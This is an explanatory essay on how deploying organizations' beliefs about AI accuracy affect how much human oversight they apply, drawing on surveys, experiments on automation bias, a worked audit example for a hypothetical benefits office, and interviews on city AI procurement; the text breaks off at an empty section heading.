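# What Organizations That Deploy AI Believe About Its Reliability, and How Those Beliefs Shape Oversight

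## How beliefs about reliability lead to more or less oversight

In human oversight of AI, people watch a system in use, check its outputs, and stop or overrule it when it goes wrong. Governments and companies rely on this as a safeguard, partly because tests before release cannot cover every situation a system will meet. Each organization that uses AI has to decide how many outputs people will check and how carefully, and that decision depends partly on how reliable its people believe the system is. They can be wrong, and if they check very little, they may not find out.

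The *provider* is the company that develops or sells an AI system, and the *deployer* is the organization that uses it in its own work. Within a deployer, people in different jobs hold the beliefs that shape oversight. Executives decide whether to adopt a system and what to spend on supervising it. *Procurement officers* run the purchase and negotiate the contract. *Practitioners* build, configure, use or supervise the system. They include front-line reviewers, who accept or reject individual outputs. These people may know little about each other's decisions. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They found that staff responsible for governing AI sometimes could not see which AI tools their colleagues were using, because cheap or free tools bypassed central review.

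Deployers hold beliefs about a system's accuracy, neutrality and failure modes. Accuracy is measured by the *error rate*, the share of a system's outputs that are wrong on the deployer's own cases. Neutrality covers *group bias*, a difference in error rates or outcomes between groups of people, and *political neutrality*, the even treatment of opposing political views in a model's outputs. A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong. For example, a chatbot may refuse to answer or invent an answer that reads well, and a reviewer who expects refusals is unlikely to look for invented answers. Staff may also never have considered how reliable a system is. One of Johnson and colleagues' interviewees described a chatbot purchase in which the team never considered that it might give incorrect information, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

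### The parts of oversight

In a hypothetical case, a city benefits office uses an AI system to check 10,000 applications a month. The provider says the system is 98% accurate and the staff believe it, so they expect about 200 errors a month. But the system gets 5% of the office's applications wrong, or 500 a month. Nobody has run a *local evaluation*, a test on the office's own cases instead of the provider's data, so nobody knows there are 300 more errors a month than expected.

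Oversight in such an office has four parts. Monitoring means following the system's outputs over time, as when an analyst counts the wrong results in a weekly sample. *Monitoring intensity* is how many outputs the analyst checks, how often and how thoroughly. Human approval means that a person allows or refuses an action in advance. For example, before the system suspends a payment, it sends a caseworker an *approval prompt*, a request for permission. *Human review* is a person's check of an output or action before or after it takes effect, as when a caseworker rereads an application that the system marked ineligible. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs or harmful actions that the caseworker stops. Incident reporting means recording an *incident*, a failure that caused harm or nearly did, such as a family losing a month's support because the system misread a payslip.

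*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, a caseworker might sign off a rejection that the payslip in the file contradicts. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) uses the term to mean "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier research to describe two kinds of error that result. People follow incorrect advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission).

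People can also trust a system too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public and West Point cadets identified aircraft using advice that was sometimes wrong. The cadets had a lower rate of automation bias than the public (3.9% versus 9.0%), but they were not correspondingly more willing to take correct advice. The goal is therefore *calibration*, a match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it proves to be.

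### From a provider's claim to an oversight budget

In the proposed feedback loop, people form beliefs about reliability from provider communications and experience. Managers set an oversight budget, meaning staff time and money for checking, to match those beliefs. That checking determines which failures anyone sees, and people revise their beliefs in light of those failures. Each study covers only one or two of these links, and none follows a single organization through the whole loop.

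*Provider communications* are everything a provider says about its system, including marketing, demonstrations, contract terms, default settings, and model and system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and limits). In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, sales representatives' demonstrations shaped employees' views of AI, and vendors often left out basic information unless someone asked. Headline accuracy figures also seem to matter. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both influenced trust more than the confidence score attached to each prediction. It also describes research in which people's trust tended to rise with experience if a system was at least 70% accurate and fall otherwise.

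A caseworker at the benefits office who checks 20 applications will usually find one error or none. That experience seems more likely to strengthen the belief in the 98% figure than to correct it.

Now consider the budget. Suppose that checking one application costs $6 in staff time and that each undetected error costs the office $200. If 2% of results are wrong, a check saves $4 on average and is not worth making. At 5% it saves $10 and is. A manager who believes the provider will therefore skip full review, save $60,000 a month and lose $100,000 to errors. The manager has reasoned correctly from a wrong number, and it costs the office $40,000 a month. (The sum assumes that a check always finds the error, which is generous.)

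Fabrizio Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, built a formal model on similar reasoning. A recruiter sees a score *s* between 0 and 1 from an AI with precision *a*, and a share *p* of all candidates are good. The probability that this candidate is good is then

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can investigate a candidate, which guarantees a correct decision but takes effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Investigating is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose half the candidates are good, the score is 0.8 and C is 0.1. With a precision of 2, P is 0.80, so the recruiter investigates and decides correctly. With a precision of 3, P is 0.94, so the recruiter accepts the AI's verdict and is wrong 6% of the time, which makes the decision less accurate even though the AI is better. Effort in the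 model depends on the precision the recruiter *believes* the AI has, so a recruiter who underrates the AI investigates more.

Dell'Acqua then tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. Some worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, and they knew how accurate their system was. Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system, followed the advice less often, and judged more accurately on a ten-point scale that combined their decisions with their confidence. Their advantage was less clear on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters with no AI.

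The recruiter study is good evidence that the quality of an AI system, when people know it, changes how much effort they put into checking its work. It is weaker evidence about the effect of belief alone, because the stated accuracy was true and the recruiters had eight practice rounds with feedback. An experiment that isolated belief would give everyone the same system and vary only the accuracy they were told it had.

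Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. They checked less after repeated success. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants could correct an AI's mistaken suggestions. They did so less often when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favorably. Participants had formed their views of AI before the experiment, so the last result is a correlation.

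### Which failures people see

An office that checks few of its AI system's decisions will learn of errors mainly from complaints. Applicants whom the system wrongly refuses may well complain, but those it wrongly approves have little reason to. The manager therefore sees only a small sample of the errors, skewed toward wrongful refusals.

Adding a reviewer does not fully solve this. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that having a human in the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with usable results. They did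 some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71, but they often reran an example that could not have exposed the defect, and in a few cases they misread evidence that did expose it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Noticing a failure seems to make people check more carefully, at least briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may account for some of the improvement.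 Because people checked better without reporting much less confidence, the effect of failures on belief looks like the least certain of the links between belief, oversight and failure.

### Other reasons for light or heavy oversight

Little oversight doesn't necessarily mean that an organization trusts its system, because budgets, staffing and law also affect how much checking happens. If the benefits office loses two of its five reviewers, checking falls even though nobody's opinion of the system has changed. Several of the city employees in Johnson and colleagues' interviews thought that monitoring performance was the vendor's job, and others doubted that their city had the capacity to do it. Neither view implies that the system works well. In one city, staff wanted to monitor a gunshot detection system, but the vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor guidance, so the staff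 had to develop their own metrics.

The law may require close oversight even when a deployer's staff are entirely confident in a system. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems must be commensurate with their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Light oversight can also be a sensible response to low stakes. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) accepts that lower-risk processing may justify a lighter approach. Because oversight can depend on law and stakes as well as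 beliefs, researchers who want to learn what people believe have to ask them, watch them closely, or change what they are told.

### Four kinds of evidence

Opinion surveys can show how common a stated belief or practice is only if the respondents resemble the population of interest, and often they do not. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and based its main analysis on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Human evaluation was the main way of judging outputs for 74% of deployed agents. But the researchers recruited respondents through their own events and professional networks, and every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question. The 74% figure also does not show whether human evaluation caught any errors.

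Interviews are better than surveys for learning people's reasons. A survey would probably have missed a purchase in which nobody thought to ask about accuracy. But Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal introductions, and the cities in their sample were mostly large, so their results cannot establish how common such purchases are. Interviewees also cannot report lapses they have not noticed, and some of those who spoke to Dissanayake and colleagues recognized theirs only after something went wrong.

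Usage logs record what people did, such as which files they opened and how long they took before approving, without relying on people's memory. But activity is a poor guide to thought. In the programming experiment, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Keystroke rate did not distinguish the two groups, so a manager who counted keystrokes would have learned little about who had checked well.

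Controlled experiments are the best way to establish cause, because the researcher decides who gets which system or which claim, but their results are hard to apply to a workplace. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did their real work and automation bias still appeared, it was much weaker. This objection applies less to Dell'Acqua's experiment, because the recruiters were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, with a bonus for accuracy. However, they did the task for only an hour, while a benefits caseworker may do their job for years.

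## Finding out what an organization believes about its AI systems

Anyone who takes charge of a deployed AI system needs to know what colleagues believe about it. Published surveys are an easy place to start, and companies released many in 2026. Their headlines conflict. Some report that executives trust AI too much or that workers hardly ever check it, while others report that workers lose hours to checking. Much of the conflict arises because the surveys ask different questions. A benefits office also can't learn what its own director expects from surveys of other organizations, so it will have to ask its own staff as well and compare their answers with a checked sample of cases.

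### Executives

Workiva, which sells software for financial and sustainability reporting, polled finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 C-level executives such as chief financial officers. It announced the results in August in *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, yet 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or an outside audience.

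The press release does not give the wording of either question. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* adds that the first question was about AI outputs in an annual report, and that 45% of executives were very confident and 39% somewhat confident. An executive who expects one figure in twenty to be wrong could still choose "somewhat confident" and be counted in the 84%.

The two results don't have to conflict, although Workiva presents them as a disconnect between belief and evidence. They add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the executives gave both answers, and the overlap could be as high as 26%. Even those who gave both answers may be right to be confident. If a company's AI produced one wrong figure in 10,000 and that figure reached the board, its executives would belong to the 26%. The 26% is still worrying because it suggests that errors get past the checks at a good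 many companies, but it is a share of executives and doesn't measure the share of outputs that were wrong.

Junko Swain, Workiva's chief accounting officer, told Accounting Today that executives might feel confident about AI in the abstract but less confident about their own organization. Only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI use. If Swain is right, respondents will answer more positively when asked about "AI" than when asked about the system their own staff use every day.

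Senior people seem to be more confident than those below them. FM Magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* compares the 84% of executives with 76% of practitioners, who in this survey are finance and risk staff below the top level. Charter, a workplace research and media company, asked a different question and found a wider gap. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody).

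Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the Charter report, told Peck that AI is good at producing an executive summary but less good at the very specific answers that individual contributors more often need. That would mean executives are judging AI by the tasks it does best. This explanation is plausible, but none of these surveys measured how accurate the respondents' systems were, so they can't show whether executives or their staff are closer to the truth. Staff could easily be too pessimistic if, for example, a caseworker remembers every failure and forgets the routine successes.

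### Engineers and other staff

At first sight, engineers look far more skeptical. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports on a survey of engineering professionals and students by Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators. In the survey, 86% used AI in their work or studies, but only 6% trusted its results without hesitation. Nearly nine in ten verified outputs before relying on them.

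The 6% and Workiva's 84% may be less far apart than they look. "At least somewhat confident" is a much weaker standard than "without hesitation", and someone who has found an AI system right 98 times in 100 could truthfully meet the first without meeting the second. Omni Calculator also included students, who may have little experience of using AI where mistakes have serious consequences.

In November, Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems, surveyed IT professionals. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 63% of them said AI spending had increased, even as hesitation about AI rose by four points. Their companies may have had good reason to spend more. Of the respondents, 91% said that returns on AI projects had met or exceeded their goals, up from 87% in 2025, and a project can pay for itself even if people have to correct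 its output. Every respondent considered agentic AI important, which calls for some caution about the sample or the question, and means this result can't be used to distinguish those who trust AI from those who are wary of it.

University surveys lend some support to the idea that AI use is rising while trust in it falls. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares 17 countries over time and finds that adoption has increased markedly since 2022 while trust has declined. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* covers 2,900 full-time workers in Britain, who were more cautious and less confident about AI than a year earlier. Still, 58% were optimistic about AI at work, compared with 56% the year before, a change small enough to be chance.

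In the largest of these surveys, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 46% were willing to trust AI (Desmarais, 2025). The survey is more independent than a software company's poll, but not fully independent, because KPMG took part. Its fieldwork ended in January 2025, so respondents were judging much weaker systems than those on sale now.

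### Whether people check the output

Cawley (2026) wrote in the October headline of *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* that "barely any workers" were verifying information from AI. Other surveys suggest that checking is more common. In the *AI Oversight Gap Report* from Resume Now, a company that helps people write résumés, 35% of workers said they reviewed AI output rarely or only occasionally before using it. SurveyMonkey (2026), in a survey with the broadcaster CNBC, reports "no signs of overreliance" among workers who use AI. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* describes research for the company UnlikelyAI in which employees of large British organizations spent almost as much time checking or redoing AI's outputs as using AI.

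These results could all be accurate, because "checking" covers everything from a glance at the first paragraph to a full recalculation. A minority of workers could also do most of the checking, which would leave the average high and many outputs unread. Self-reports are also weak evidence here, since few people will tell an interviewer that they forward work they haven't read. Even when people do check, they can miss errors, as they did with most of the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment.

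How much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to how much they check its output. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, yet Desmarais reports that most employees admitted they did not fact-check its results before using them at work. People who distrust a system may still skip checks because checking is hard. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the work of Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who points out that a person writing a document generally knows when it is done, while a person checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. Since there is no obvious point at which to stop checking, a busy employee may not check at all.

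Conversely, a director may trust a system that the staff avoid. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026) reports that in a survey by the software company WalkMe, 54% of employees had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and completed tasks manually. They may have found the tools slow or awkward rather than inaccurate. The Charter survey measured whether executives trusted AI over their own judgment, but not whether they followed its advice on important decisions.

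Training may narrow the gap between doubting an output and checking it. Lockey and Gillespie, in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that AI literacy and training go together with more critical use of AI and fewer errors. They also report that less than half of employees have received any training or policy guidance. The link is a correlation, and careful organizations may simply be the ones that train their staff. (Lockey's post receives funding from a partnership with KPMG Australia.)

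### How wording and sponsorship tilt results

"Confident" can mean confident in one's own skill with AI or confident in what the AI produces. TrustedTech surveyed employees in Britain and the United States, and *AI confidence gap opens between senior & junior staff* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 73% of British decision-makers felt confident using AI at work, compared with 44% of junior employees. These figures measure the first kind of confidence. A junior employee could feel clumsy with a chatbot and still believe everything it produces.

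Trust also varies with the kind of AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that in a survey for the software company SAS, about three-quarters of decision-makers trusted generative AI and 66% trusted AI agents.

Survey figures for AI errors that reach the board depend heavily on which events are counted. *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (IBM, 2026) reports 80%, about three times Workiva's 26%. IBM's figure covers any AI-related incident that reached the board or senior leadership, presumably including those that staff caught early and escalated as they should, while Workiva's covers errors that internal audits detected after they had got out. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds that IBM's figures are based on executives' reports, not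 an independent audit of failures.

Grouping survey answers differently can change the impression they give. When Resume Now asked workers in June 2026 how their trust in AI had changed over a year, 27% said it had increased, 37% said it had stayed about the same and 8% said it had decreased. The other 28% had not been using AI at work a year earlier. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* summarizes this as trust having "increased or stayed the same" for 64%. It would be equally accurate to say that trust had decreased or stayed the same for 45%. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) gives all four answers, but describes the first three as shares of the workers who already used AI. The four add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the workers surveyed. Among those who already used AI, trust rose for about 38% and fell for 11%.

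The table below shows who paid for the main surveys and whom they reached. Published accounts mostly paraphrase the survey questions, so the last column also gives paraphrases.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents and date | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workiva | Reporting-software company | 2,272 professionals, including 847 executives; May 2026 | Confidence in the accuracy of AI outputs in an annual report without human review |
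| Charter, in Peck | Workplace research and media company | 5,002 US office workers who use AI, at companies with 100 or more employees; August 2026 | Trust in AI over one's own judgment |
| Omni Calculator, in Allwork.Space | Calculator website | Over 400 engineering professionals and students; published February 2026 | Trust in AI results without hesitation |
| Riverbed, in Mousicos | IT-monitoring company | IT professionals; published November 2026 | AI spending and hesitation about AI |
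| Resume Now | Résumé service | Over 1,000 employed US adults | How often workers review AI output before using it |
| IBM | Technology company | 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates; September 2026 | Whether an AI-related incident reached the board or senior leadership |
| Melbourne and KPMG, in Desmarais | University and consulting firm | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries; November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI |

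Sponsors can get a result that suits them without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and which answers go in the headline. Workiva's announcement also reports that 45% of executives expect to need software for traceability and audit, and Workiva sells similar software. UnlikelyAI's research presents time spent on checking as lost productivity, while Resume Now presents a lack of checking as an oversight gap.

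Accounting Today lists several more surveys in which respondents' confidence exceeded their results. In one by the accounting firm Schellman, 74% of AI governance professionals believed they could pass an AI compliance audit, while 65% said their organizations had experienced incidents or near-misses in the past two years. In another, by the data extraction company Parseur, 88% of US business leaders were confident in the data feeding their analytics and AI systems, while 69% at least sometimes found errors in data taken from documents. The agreement between these surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because each sponsor sells something that a worried executive might buy and would have had little reason to publicize a finding that executives' confidence was justified.

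Retelling adds further errors, so it is worth tracing a figure back to the original report. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, writes that the audits caught mistakes "before they reached" outsiders or the board, which reverses the meaning of the 26% figure. Associations Now (2026) attributes the 26% to all respondents instead of to executives, and puts the sample at more than 2,700, while Workiva's release gives 2,272.

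### What people believe after they see an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, tested how seeing an algorithm make mistakes affects people's trust in it. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. One task was to forecast the success of MBA students. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive a human's mistakes more easily than the model's.

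Later experiments narrowed the finding. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency: people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. This is fairly consistent with the original finding, because their participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues tested advisers people had seen fail and advisers they had not. Participants relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but once they knew both advisers and had seen them err, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human. Showing participants that the algorithm could learn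 offset this difference.

These experiments gave people clear feedback, which many workplaces don't. That may be why many more of Resume Now's respondents gained trust in AI over a year of use than lost it. Even visible errors barely reduced confidence among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

Even someone who reacts sensibly to errors can't learn much from a few cases. If a caseworker checks 20 applications and finds one error, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. One caseworker may dismiss the error as a fluke, while another decides that the system is useless. An organization that wants to know what its people believed while running the system therefore has to ask them before showing them any test results.

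### A belief audit

A belief audit compares what people expect of a system with what a sample of its work contains. For the benefits office, it could go like this:

1. Define an error before asking anyone about it. In this office, an error is an eligibility result that an experienced caseworker would change after reading the whole file.
2. Ask the director, the procurement officer, the analyst who configures the system and the caseworkers separately, so that nobody defers to the most senior person in the room. Each of them answers three questions. Out of 100 results, how many are wrong? What is the worst failure that is likely to happen in the next year? Who would notice it?
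3. Write down the answers, along with each person's reason for the number, before anyone sees a result.
4. Draw cases at random from everything the system processed in the past month. Complaints and flagged cases would skew the sample.
5. Have experienced caseworkers decide each sampled case without seeing the system's result, and then compare the two. This guards against automation bias.
6. Compare the count, and the kinds of error, with each person's answers.

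The question about 100 results should refer to the system's output before anybody corrects it, because people often count human review as part of an AI system's reliability. In a survey by the outsourcing company Connext, reported in Human Resources Director's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*, 70% of US workers who use AI defined reliable AI as AI plus some human review. A director who says "two in 100" might mean two errors that remain after the caseworkers have fixed the rest. Asking for a number also gives an answer that a sample of cases could prove wrong, unlike "somewhat confident".

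Suppose the four roles give these answers:

| Role | Errors expected per 100 | Worst likely failure | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 2 | The system is offline for a day | Caseworkers |
| Procurement officer | 2 | The provider withdraws the product | The provider would give notice |
| Analyst | 4 | The system misreads scanned payslips | Caseworkers |
| Caseworkers (typical answer) | 8 | The system refuses a family that qualifies | The analyst, or the family |

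The office then checks 200 cases and finds 10 errors, or 5%. A different 200 cases would probably have given a somewhat different number, so the office needs a range of plausible rates. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well when errors are rare, gives

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the observed error rate (0.05), *n* is the number of cases (200) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The top line comes to 0.0596 ± 0.0317 and the bottom line to 1.0192, so the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. Ranges calculated in this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

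The director's 2% lies outside the interval. If the director were right, the office would expect 4 errors in 200 cases and would find 10 or more less than 1% of the time. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1−p)/n), gives an interval of 2.0% to 8.0%, which puts the director's figure right at the edge, but this formula is less accurate for small error rates. A sample of 50 would have been too small. With 2 errors in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, which includes the director's 2%.

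The analyst's 4% and the caseworkers' 8% both lie inside the audit's interval, so the office can't yet tell which of them is better calibrated. The audit also falls slightly short of proving that the office should review every case. At the office's costs for checks and errors, full review pays for itself when more than 3% of results are wrong, and the interval reaches just below 3%. The best estimate is still 5%, and at that rate the office loses $40,000 a month by skipping review. At $6 a case, the audit cost $1,200. Even if its more careful checks cost five times as much, the office could pay for several more samples with less than a month's losses.

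The other two questions may be more useful than the error rate. Suppose seven of the 10 errors are approvals of people who did not qualify. No one in the office named that as a likely failure, so nobody was looking for it. The analyst expected caseworkers to notice misread payslips, while the caseworkers half expected the analyst to catch wrongful refusals. The office can test these expectations by tracing each error back through its records. If one of the three families the system wrongly refused had complained, and nobody had noticed the other nine errors, then the expectation that someone would notice was correct for one error in 10.

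The reasons people gave for their numbers help explain the gap. The caseworkers were thinking of their own cases. The director got the 2% from the procurement officer, who had taken it from the provider's proposal.

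## How purchasing rules decide which questions get asked

Nobody who approved the benefits office's purchase had to ask how the provider had arrived at the 2%. A public body's purchasing rules determine who examines a product before the organization commits to it, and what they check. Much of the evidence on how this works for AI comes from interviews Johnson and colleagues held in seven US cities.

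### The seven-city study

The researchers spoke to the 19 employees between December 2023 and June 2024, starting with their own contacts in four cities. They invited eight cities, and seven agreed to take part. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and interviewees described how a purchase involving AI would normally go. The researchers compared these accounts with the city's procurement handbook, AI policy and contract templates where they could.

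Ten of the 19 participants worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and three in cities of fewer than 200,000. Most had jobs in IT or innovation departments, so the study covers the people who supervise purchases better than the caseworkers who use the products. The cities were just starting to write rules for AI, and some will have changed them since.

A full competitive purchase had up to six steps:

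1. Planning: an employee identifies a use for AI.
2. Solicitation: the city invites competing proposals, often through a request for proposals (RFP), which describes what it needs.
3. Review and award: employees score the proposals and choose a winner.
4. Contract negotiation: the city and the provider agree on terms.
5. Legislation: in some cities, the council votes on the contract.
6. Deployment: staff start using the system.

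In one city, ten evaluators scored each provider from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the project team's qualifications, then met to choose three providers for a live demonstration. A provider could score well on both criteria even if its system got one benefits case in 20 wrong. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a provider's paywall, so they had little chance to evaluate it locally first. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 18 interviewees, describes some ways around this, including short trial contracts.

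### Routes that skip the steps

Many AI tools reach staff without going through most of these steps. Cities let employees use a government purchasing card to buy things below a set price at their own discretion. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the threshold was a way to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest.

Price is a poor guide to the risk of an AI system. One of the cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Suppose the benefits office's city requires competitive bidding only for purchases above $50,000 a year, and the eligibility system costs $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. The office could buy it without competitive bidding. If 5% of results are wrong and nobody reviews them, the errors would cost the office $1.2 million a year, about 33 times the price of the system.

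Donated software can escape scrutiny altogether. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how police in New Orleans used predictive software from Palantir to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not need the usual council debate and approval, and council members did not know the partnership existed.

Cities also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has negotiated, often without changing it. This can save months. One chief information officer told Johnson and colleagues that state contracts were appealing because the state had "all the compliance". The state may well have checked security and price, but it is unlikely to have tested the system on the city's own cases.

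A city can also acquire AI through something it bought for another purpose. Providers add AI features to office software that thousands of employees already use, often without telling the city. One city hired a firm to grade its streets so it could allocate construction money, and later discovered that a proprietary AI model was assigning the grades. The contract was for a professional service, and nobody had thought of it as a technology purchase.

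Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. That is plausible, but it is based on interviewees' accounts rather than a count of purchases.

### What an ordinary software review misses

In many of the cities, the only review that applied to AI was the IT department's review for all software. Reviewers looked at security, usability, ease of setup and compatibility with existing systems. They did not usually ask whether the product worked, because buyers of ordinary software often assume that its developers have "programmed [it] correctly".

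The assumption is more reasonable for conventional software. Developers write its rules by hand and can, at least in theory, make it accurate by design, according to *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, a guide by the same research team (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025). A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and even its developers can't fully predict what it will do. If a payroll program multiplies hours by the wrong rate, someone can find and fix the faulty line. An eligibility system that learned from typed payslips may misread handwritten ones even though its code runs as intended.

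Reviewers therefore tend not to ask whether the output measures what the office needs to know, or how the system performs when conditions change, such as when applicants or documents differ from those in the training data. LocalGov Expo's *Buying AI responsibly* (2026), a page for British council buyers, warns that an AI model can also change after the council has installed it, while conventional purchasing assumes a system will behave after launch as it did in the demonstration.

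### What the buyers believed

Johnson and colleagues report that many interviewees mentioned data security, ownership and privacy as risks of AI, but far fewer mentioned inaccuracy. An ordinary software review covers the first three. The interviewers had avoided steering them toward particular risks, so the answers show what came to mind. Most interviewees would presumably have agreed that AI makes mistakes if asked.

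Some city employees knew that they didn't know enough to ask about AI's risks. "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," a procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues, adding that she was not doing her job if she could not protect the city from them. Others were wrong about their own organization. One believed that the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

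In that situation, a sales demonstration can easily become the main source of information. The interviews can't show how much demonstrations changed staff views, because nobody recorded what staff expected before and after seeing one. Beliefs also varied with local policy. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance rules spoke much more positively about AI for policing and "smart city" projects. The rules may have made staff more cautious, or cities whose staff were already wary may have been more likely to pass them.

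Asking a question helps only if someone can judge the answer. One city asked providers for a model's R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that the model accounts for. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy specialist there, said her department did not know what value would be good enough.

### From an unasked question to missing oversight

If a team buys a chatbot without discussing wrong answers, as the team described by Johnson and colleagues did, its RFP will probably contain no accuracy requirement. Evaluators then have no accuracy criterion to score, and lawyers have no accuracy promise to write into the contract. A year later, an analyst who wants to measure the error rate may have no right to the chatbot's records, and the provider may have no duty to report failures. The steps after planning are an inference, because Johnson and colleagues do not describe the team's contract.

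They do report similar outcomes elsewhere. Three interviewees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after the system had caused harm. Cities often did not renegotiate. One city that was struggling to reach its provider found that the contract limited it to five support calls. Some providers refused to hand over data they had collected on employees or residents, or to let a city switch off new AI features.

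Some outcomes were better. One drone provider was open about where its system was inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those environments. Rebecca, an IT director, asked another provider for basic performance information and was told it was "proprietary". Under her city's policy, that answer was unacceptable and she had the authority to refuse the purchase, so she did. Reviewers in other cities lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the provider had not met the city's standards.

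### Evidence from other buyers

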